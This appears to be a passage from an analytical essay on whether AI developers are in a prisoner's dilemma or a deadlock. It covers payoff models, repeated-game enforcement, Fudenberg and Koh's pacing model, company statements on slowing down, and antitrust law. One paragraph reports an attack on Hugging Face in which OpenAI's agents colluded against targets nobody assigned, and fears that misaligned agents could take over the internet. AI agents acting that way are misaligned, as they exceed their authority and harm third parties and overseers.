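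This result is about dividing a given industry into more companies. But a new developer often brings its own investors and computing power, which increases the industry's total resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous. If there are only a few firms, extra resources may let each do more safety work as well as go faster.

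When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma with q2 at 12 percent, where each developer expects −10.8 from a general race but −14 from staying out. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm every firm whether or not it took part, so each might as well join the race and hope to come first.

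That reasoning fails if taking part adds enough to the risk, and it also overlooks the effect on rivals. In the same model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down, which can leave all of them better off. Adding a government project could also lower the risk by making private firms more cautious, but only if the project put safety before speed.

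## Would developers rather all slow down than all race?

The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race even though each expects to lose by racing, so they would all gain by stopping together. Real developers may instead prefer a general race to general restraint. In that case P is greater than R, and AI development is a deadlock. Developers in a deadlock are not failing to cooperate, because they have nothing to agree on, and an enforcer that slowed them down would impose something none of them wanted.

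The idea comes from the study of relations between states. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, noted that game theorists had paid little attention to deadlocks because the outcome is easy to predict. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, they would have an arms race. He wrote, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock", and advised asking only then why the two sides had missed a common interest.

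American and Soviet negotiators seemed close to a disarmament treaty in May 1955, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified papers to argue that the US government had not wanted an agreement at the time, so the game was a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### A deadlock in numbers

In the examples from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning with safe AI is worth 10 (W), losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −10 (L), and the harm from a catastrophe is 90 (D). The winner's gain and the loser's loss cancel out, so two developers could never both prefer a race to building nothing.

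Now suppose that L is only −2, perhaps because the loser keeps many of its customers and its staff benefit from safe superintelligence like everyone else. The average of W and L is then 4, and the payoff from mutual racing is

P = 4(1 − q) − 90q = 4 − 94q.

Mutual restraint is still worth 0, so the developers prefer to race as long as q, the probability of catastrophe, is below 4/94, or about 4.3 percent.

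| | q = 2 percent | q = 7 percent | q = 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 2.1 | −2.6 | −10.1 |
| S | −3.8 | −8.2 | −15.2 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Promises to share the winner's gains make a slowdown easier to keep, but they also make a race more attractive relative to a ban. If L rose to 0, the developers would prefer racing until q reached 5.3 percent.

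Restraint in this table means never building superintelligence. If it meant going more slowly instead, a deadlock would be harder to get, because each developer would still have an even chance of winning and only the risk and the date would change. With these numbers, each percentage point of risk lowers a developer's payoff by 0.94. Suppose each year of delay lowers it by 0.4. A developer would then accept a delay of two years, but not three, to cut the risk from 2 to 1 percent. To cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, it would accept even a 20-year delay.

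### The case against delay

A developer might prefer that all developers race because it thinks the danger is small, doubts that extra time would make AI much safer, or would lose a great deal by waiting.

People who want AI soon often point to medicine. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026) quantifies this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

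Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it is safe. If q is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any q below 97 percent. If safe superintelligence gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while AI becomes safer, the best choice is often a delay, usually of less than ten years. His model treats an average of 40 years left to live as a one in 40 chance of dying each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly 2.5 percentage points. That threshold seems too high for a short delay, because a death rate of one in 40 would kill about 200 million people a year. At 170,000 deaths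 a day, the actual total is about 62 million, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. By that count, a one-year delay would save lives if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Bostrom's argument does not favour an unrestrained race either. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI, when they can study the real system. In many of his scenarios it is best to build AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, or in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer with a rival a few weeks behind could hardly pause that long without being overtaken. Developers who accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions could still want an agreement to make the pause possible, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

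Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today. Counting the loss of all future generations would make extinction far worse and longer delays easier to justify. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the acceptable risk for humanity at a few percent, much lower than 97 percent, but also finds that selfish people should accept more.

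Even selfish reasoning doesn't give every executive a motive to hurry. In Bostrom's model, old, sick and poor people should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and content do. Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, are rich and in their early forties, so they can wait longer than most.

Money gives developers a more immediate reason to hurry. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic would tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. Delaying such revenue reduces its present value, even if all rivals wait too.

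### What the companies say they want

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or briefly halting frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to take part.

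The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also asked for the option to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories feared that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and wrote that society might need to buy time. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

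They also disagreed with each other, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. In a personal comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Some of the others may have wanted only a precaution.

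A developer can prefer to race for now and still want a way for all developers to stop later. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that q is 2 percent and a 20 percent chance that q is 15 percent, and expects to find out which before it is too late. With L at −2, a race among all developers that nobody can stop is worth 0.8 × 2.1 − 0.2 × 10.1, or about −0.3. If they could all stop on learning that q was 15 percent, the race would be worth about 1.7. The developer would therefore sign a statement like *Pacing the Frontier*, even though it might well be in a deadlock.

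Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He was worried about the recent acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had worked together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet. His plan begins with outside evaluators and coordination between companies, and ends with democratic governments trying to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

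Amodei thinks the pause proposed by others in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. If he is right, the payoffs in 2023 were close to those of a deadlock, since a delay would have had drawbacks and added little safety. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So R can rise above P as AI improves, even if nobody's values change.

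Three of his rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. According to Axios, Altman had already told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement.

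None of these endorsements specified how much slower to go. A company might prefer a three-month delay to a general race but choose the race over a three-year delay. R would then be greater than P for the three-month delay but not for the three-year one.

Zuckerberg openly disagreed. For him, the question is whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or whether it will be "a tool that empowers everyone" (Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026)). He was surprised that the debate was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. In an August essay covered by Fortune (2026), he argued that open-source AI is the fairer path.

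This position is close to a deadlock, though Zuckerberg may reach it mainly by giving R a low value. If he believes that a slowdown would leave superintelligence to a few leading companies, he has a reason to oppose a slowdown even if he thinks a race is risky. He also has a commercial reason, because Meta had no model among the top three on Artificial Analysis' index in July, and a slowdown that froze the ranking would have left it behind.

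### Are the statements cheap?

The companies kept racing while they called for a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made AI safe enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models.

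That looks hypocritical, but it doesn't show whether R is greater than P, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a developer that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would keep spending and releasing models.

Critics have proposed tests of sincerity that have the same problem. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to "stand by your words" and pause, Axios reported. In June, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's argument that the company with the best model could slow self-improvement by letting everyone else use that model but not using it for its own frontier research. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, said Anthropic was doing the opposite. But failing either test would show only that a company didn't want to hold back alone (P > S).

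David Sacks, a former Trump official, set a somewhat better test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The two companies could have slowed down together, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers might have carried on, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. So a refusal would also fit a prisoner's dilemma.

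A company's response to a binding rule is more revealing. It should welcome a workable rule that holds everyone back if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and fight one if it is a deadlock. Curi and colleagues report that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His accusation is general and doesn't show what each AI company has lobbied for. Tegmark similarly claims that AI companies stalled regulation for years, but a company may oppose a rule because it is badly designed. In Amodei's favour, he followed his September essay with a November proposal for legal speed limits.

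Words can carry some information even when they cost nothing. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that each know their own wish to arm but not the other's. Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so one might expect all of them to say they are peaceful. The model has an equilibrium in which they don't:

- A country that will arm whatever happens says it is peaceful, to keep its rival unarmed.
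- A country with little wish to arm says the same, for the same reason.
- A country in between, which wants above all to do what its rival does, says it is aggressive. This makes its rival more likely to arm, but it then knows what to expect.

If countries that always arm are rare, such talk can lower the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But the most aggressive countries send peaceful messages, as the most peaceful ones do. Every AI company would similarly like its rivals to slow down, so we should expect a company to praise Amodei's essay whether it meant the praise or planned to keep racing.

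Asking a government for rules is riskier for a developer than talking to a rival, because the government might impose them. In September, with elections less than two months away, lawmakers were looking for ways to act on AI. On September 4, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had called on the companies to pace development together. The federal government seemed much less likely to impose rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already rejected a pause, and President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports. A developer that wanted to race could therefore support federal limits with little risk of getting them soon.

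The companies may also have been choosing between kinds of regulation. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Sanders wanted. A company could prefer a mild slowdown to a ban and still prefer an unregulated race to both.

Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is stronger evidence because it may have cost the company money. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But investors already preferred Anthropic's shares to OpenAI's, so he may have had other reasons to wait. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

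Karpf is also sceptical of the one step Anthropic took alone. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. If Anthropic paid them well, they would depend on it, and if it didn't, they would probably end up applying for jobs there. A company could accept such evaluators without giving up much freedom to race.

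### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics accept that leading developers want a general slowdown but say they want it for the wrong reasons. Karpf writes that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was winning the race at the time. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies rather than the public. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell cheap generic versions of their drugs.

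If the critics are right, R is greater than P, but for commercial reasons. Suppose two leading companies each take in 10 a year and spend 8 of it on developing new models, for a profit of 2. If both halve their spending and keep their customers, each makes 6. If only one halves its spending, it loses 6 in sales to the other, so it makes 0 and the other makes 8. T, R, P and S are then 8, 6, 2 and 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma even if AI poses no danger.

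Enforcement would help these companies and harm their customers, who would wait longer for better models. Two shops that want to fix their prices are in the same position, and the law rightly stops them. In the original story, too, the two prisoners gain by staying silent together, but the public may be better off if they confess. So if developers would rather all slow down than all race (R > P), that doesn't by itself give the public a reason to enforce a slowdown.

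If only the leading developers slowed down, open-weight models a few months behind them would soon catch up and take many of their customers. A company that wanted to protect its profits would therefore want limits on its followers most of all.

The charge is strongest against restrictions on open-weight models, which the *Anthropic Armageddon* article treats as the first part of Amodei's programme, and weaker against speed limits that apply only at the frontier. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies whose models are not at the frontier. But he also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and that advantage would be hard to keep if followers could catch up freely.

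Whatever a company's motives for supporting a slowdown, its effect on the public would depend on how much it reduced the risk of extinction. The public would gain if the risk fell by several percentage points, even if Anthropic's shareholders gained too, but would lose if the risk barely fell, even if Amodei were entirely sincere. His motives matter mainly because outsiders rely on companies like his for much of what they know about the danger.

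### When developers want different things

A single developer that prefers everyone racing to everyone slowing down is enough to block a voluntary agreement. Oye calls this situation a deadlock, because no agreement can then benefit everyone. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, classify each country's preferences separately and then combine them, which suits an industry whose leaders disagree.

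Suppose L is −2 and two developers differ only about the danger. One thinks q is 2 percent and has the payoffs of a deadlock. The other thinks q is 7 percent and has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, but only the worried developer would welcome an enforcer. If both held back, the worried developer would expect to gain 2.6 and the optimist would expect to lose 2.1. If the payoffs stand for money, the worried developer could pay the optimist 2.3 to accept a ban, and both would expect to be better off. The ban would still need enforcement, because each would do better by breaking it.

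The optimist might also change its mind about the danger, or its staff might change its policy. Evangelista stresses that a government's position in arms talks depends on rival groups at home, and a company's position may likewise depend on rival groups inside it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day Zuckerberg's opposing article appeared in the Wall Street Journal. Meta doesn't have a single preference the way a player in a game does, although Zuckerberg has the final say.

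A few developers determined to race can also lead others to race when they would rather hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, when countries hold no talks, even a tiny chance of meeting a country that always arms can make an arms race certain. Countries that are almost as inclined to arm do so as a precaution, which gives slightly more peaceful countries a reason to arm, and so on until every country arms.

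Chinese developers may be the least interested in slowing down. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China, and Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones. By most estimates, that lead was a few months in 2026. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would therefore require Chinese developers to slow down too.

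## Can rival developers keep to restraint without an outside enforcer?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy, so every developer races. But AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. If one developer abandons restraint, the others may race in response, and that prospect can be enough to deter it. So restraint doesn't necessarily need an outside enforcer.

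### The threat of permanent racing

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. δ is low if the developer is impatient or thinks the game may be over by then.

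A developer that is tempted to cheat can compare two streams of payoffs:

1. If it keeps to restraint, it gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total.
2. If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that restraint is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.
4. Solving for δ gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

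With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/4, so restraint can last if the next period counts at least half as much as this one. Ordinary impatience doesn't prevent this, since a company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year gives a payoff three months away a weight of about 0.98. A large payoff for cheating is more of a problem. If T were 500, the weight would have to be at least 0.996.

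The threat is only partly believable. If one developer is sure to race forever, the other does best to race too, because P is greater than S. But both would be better off returning to restraint after a breach, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from racing. If its rival would retaliate for only two periods, δ would have to be at least 0.62 for restraint to hold. With only one period of retaliation, δ would have to be 1, meaning that the developer cared about the future as much as the present.

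Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even two patient developers will race in every period if each expects the other to race, and neither can change this by holding back alone.

### Cheating that stays hidden

The formula assumes that the rival notices cheating after one period. If cheating stays hidden for three periods, the cheater gets T three times before the general race begins. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating only if R ≥ (1 − δ³)T + δ³P. With the same payoffs, δ³ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79, or about 0.94 if cheating stays hidden for 12 periods.

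Developers that can't monitor each other reliably may also wrongly conclude that a rival has cheated. If there is a 5 percent chance in each period that one of them makes this mistake, restraint will collapse after 20 periods on average, even though nobody has cheated. The developers could protect themselves by forgiving a first offence, but that would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

### When the race can end

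The threat of retaliation deters a developer only if it expects future rounds. If both developers knew which round was the last, neither would hold back in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real developers don't know when the race will end, but the chance that it will end soon lowers δ. If a developer's δ would be 0.98 from impatience alone, an even chance that the game stops before the next round lowers it to 0.49, which is just too low for restraint to last.

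A race that someone can win outright weakens the threat further, because a winner has nothing to fear from the loser. Suppose a cheater has a probability w of gaining a permanent lead before its rival responds, and then gets T in every later period instead of P. The required weight becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − P)(1 − w)).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weight on future payoffs must be at least 0.67 if w is 25 percent and 0.83 if w is 40 percent. If w is above 50 percent, no amount of patience is enough. An agreement could therefore hold for years and then fail just as AI became able to improve itself, because a head start might then be decisive. Developers that expected this might start cheating earlier.

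The possibility of catastrophe weakens the threat of retaliation. If a catastrophe could happen even while both developers held back, each would expect less from future cooperation and so have less to lose by cheating. If the cheater's own AI caused a catastrophe before the rival responded, the retaliation would never come. And if a general race were so dangerous that the game was chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would do better not to retaliate, and the cheater could count on that.

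The same danger can make the threat unnecessary, though, because a developer that cheated would also suffer in a catastrophe. To find out which effect is stronger, we need a model in which the danger depends on what the developers do.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh built such a model to find out when profit-maximizing firms could slow to a safe pace without a government. It has two firms and works like this:

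- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past development.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm can affect it.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is a hazard, which may grow with that firm's distance above it.
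- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises at the rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

Racing means developing at speed 1 whatever happens. Pacing depends on the firms' positions. Two firms that are level at the threshold both develop at speed g, so they stay on it and run no risk. If they are level below it, they race up to it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait.

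The results depend on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Fudenberg and Koh compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs. They first consider strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold, not on who cheated in the past.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
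|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No; firms level at the threshold can't pace forever |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

As an invented example, suppose a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent. Suppose also that the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then monthly hazards of 0.5 and 1.5 percent, or about a 6 and 16 percent chance of disaster over a year.

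Profits grow by 1 percent a month if both firms race and by half a percent if both pace, so racing together is worth the risk only if the hazard is below half a percent a month. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, because the growth from its own development falls from 3 to 1.5 percent a month while its rival's development hurts it as much as before. It will therefore slow down against a rival determined to race only to escape a hazard of more than 1.5 percent.

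Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in a deadlock, so threats can't help and only an outside authority could slow them. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, as in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, slowing down earns the leader only about 1.5 percent less than racing from the start, but that is enough to make it race.

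Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms remember who cheated and threaten to race forever. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the firms would carry out the threat, and pacing can then last forever if and only if each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing. This requires no separate condition, such as a δ of at least 0.5, because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and responds immediately, so a cheater never gets far enough ahead to profit.

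### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold in the example rose at 90 percent of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.5 percent a month to 0.1 and 0.3 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research encouraged developers to race faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep the danger at zero by staying on the threshold, whereas Gan's developers always face some. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress close to full speed doesn't rule out the racing equilibrium if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

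Patience helps firms keep to restraint if the hazard grows as AI moves further above the threshold, because the worst risks of a race then come late and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because it gives a cheater time to build a lead. In an extension of the model, each new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag before deployment and affects profits and risk only once deployed. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't pace at any lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace at every lag, though racing is also an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough.

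How short depends on the hazard. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the earlier example, assuming the firms discount the future by 2 percent a month.

| Hazard per month | Longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | None |
| 0.6 percent | About 7 months |
| 1 percent | About 40 months |
| 2 percent | Any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to sustain pacing, even a normal delay before release could ruin it. Anthropic, for instance, kept the first version of Claude to itself for at least seven months. At higher hazards, secrecy does much less damage. These lags are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values of α, β and the hazard.

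### What the model leaves out

Both firms in the model know the hazard. Real developers may disagree about it, and the most optimistic one could again set off a race. If one firm in the example put the hazard at 0.3 percent a month and the other at 1 percent, both would race, although the second would prefer that both paced. The model also gives the firms a threshold they can see, but real developers could not tell whether they had passed it until they agreed on how safe their methods were.

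With more than two developers, one that welcomed a race could make pacing impossible, because the threat of a race would not deter it. It would also be harder to tell who had cheated in a larger group, and threatening to punish everyone for one member's cheating would make the agreement fragile.

No firm in the model can win outright. A firm that falls behind keeps earning money and can go on racing, so it can always retaliate. The model therefore overstates the prospects for restraint in a race towards an AI that could shut every rival out. But it also understates them by assuming that firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

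The leader also races forever if AI is already far above the threshold when the firms start to think about pacing. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so the leader would bear both the risk and the lost growth while it waited for safety research to catch up. Developers that could have paced at first may therefore lose the chance by waiting too long.

Even when pacing works, the leader loses its lead because it waits while the other firm catches up. This conflicts with Amodei's hope that companies can pace themselves without giving up commercial advantage.

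Firms may not choose the safest self-enforcing agreement, because the agreement also serves their own interests. In part of the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone to some risk of disaster.

### Can developers see what their rivals are training?

Developers mostly have to take each other's word for what they are training. The public knows about OpenAI's pauses in 2026 because OpenAI announced them. If it had resumed secretly, its rivals might have found out only when the next model appeared.

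In an essay published in June, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This resembles the repeated-game strategy of holding back as long as one's rival does. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the 2023 open letter changed nothing because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

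Developers can make themselves easier to watch without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its progress before deployment, because this makes pacing possible where secrecy would have ruled it out. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the lag in seeing a firm's progress. But a developer that revealed too much could help its rivals catch up.

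Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that would also set out when developers should stop. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme would define cheating in advance, which makes a threat of retaliation much more useful. It would also look like an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce.

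### Is it legal to agree on a slower pace?

American competition law treats agreeing to slow down differently from slowing down alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A developer that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it runs little risk under Section 1.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. If a court decided that a joint pause was an agreement to restrict output, the companies would lose however dangerous their models were.

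Felstead finds that the risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate; the contracts could still work like a joint restriction |
| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High; a court might treat it as illegal per se |

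The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies have made an agreement.

Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by states that don't have to follow federal policy.

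In September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

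The accusation seems weak on the facts, since none of the four said how much slower it would go, and OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models that autumn. But it matters to whether developers can keep to restraint without an outside enforcer. In theory, they could do so without a contract if each announced that it would hold back as long as its rivals did, and then watched them. If a court treated such announcements and replies as an agreement, even this form of restraint would be legally dangerous.

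Antitrust worries also seem to discourage much less ambitious cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers, and had not discussed how to counter it. All of them would gain from stopping distillation, so a simple wish to race doesn't explain their silence. The article's writers are not neutral, because their institute helped with a bill to change the law. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse for not cooperating.

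Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

### Proposals to change the law

The federal government has recently given companies less guidance on cooperating with competitors. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on the subject, which dated from 2000. The American Action Forum notes that the agencies told companies to consult the statutes and past cases instead. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, according to the Mercatus Center. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security says the answer often takes months. Guidance from the agencies also wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

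On July 23, two senators and two members of the House, drawn equally from both parties, introduced a bill that would. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, among other things. The companies would have to meet these conditions:

- The agreement must be meant to reduce one of six kinds of risk. They include help with weapons of mass destruction, a substantial loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such outcomes likely.
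- The companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they begin, and describe the risk and the planned restriction.
- If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for this purpose alone. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did.

The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase these risks overall.

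The bill would cover a joint slowdown in training as well as conversations about safety. But its requirement about purpose could cause trouble if a slowdown also saved the leading companies billions in development costs, because they would have to convince a court that the savings had hardly influenced them. The bill would also remove a penalty for cooperating without creating one for cheating, so the companies would still have to rely on retaliation unless they wrote their agreement as a contract and asked a court to enforce it.

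Earlier in 2026, senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Powerful opponents include Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration also objected, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

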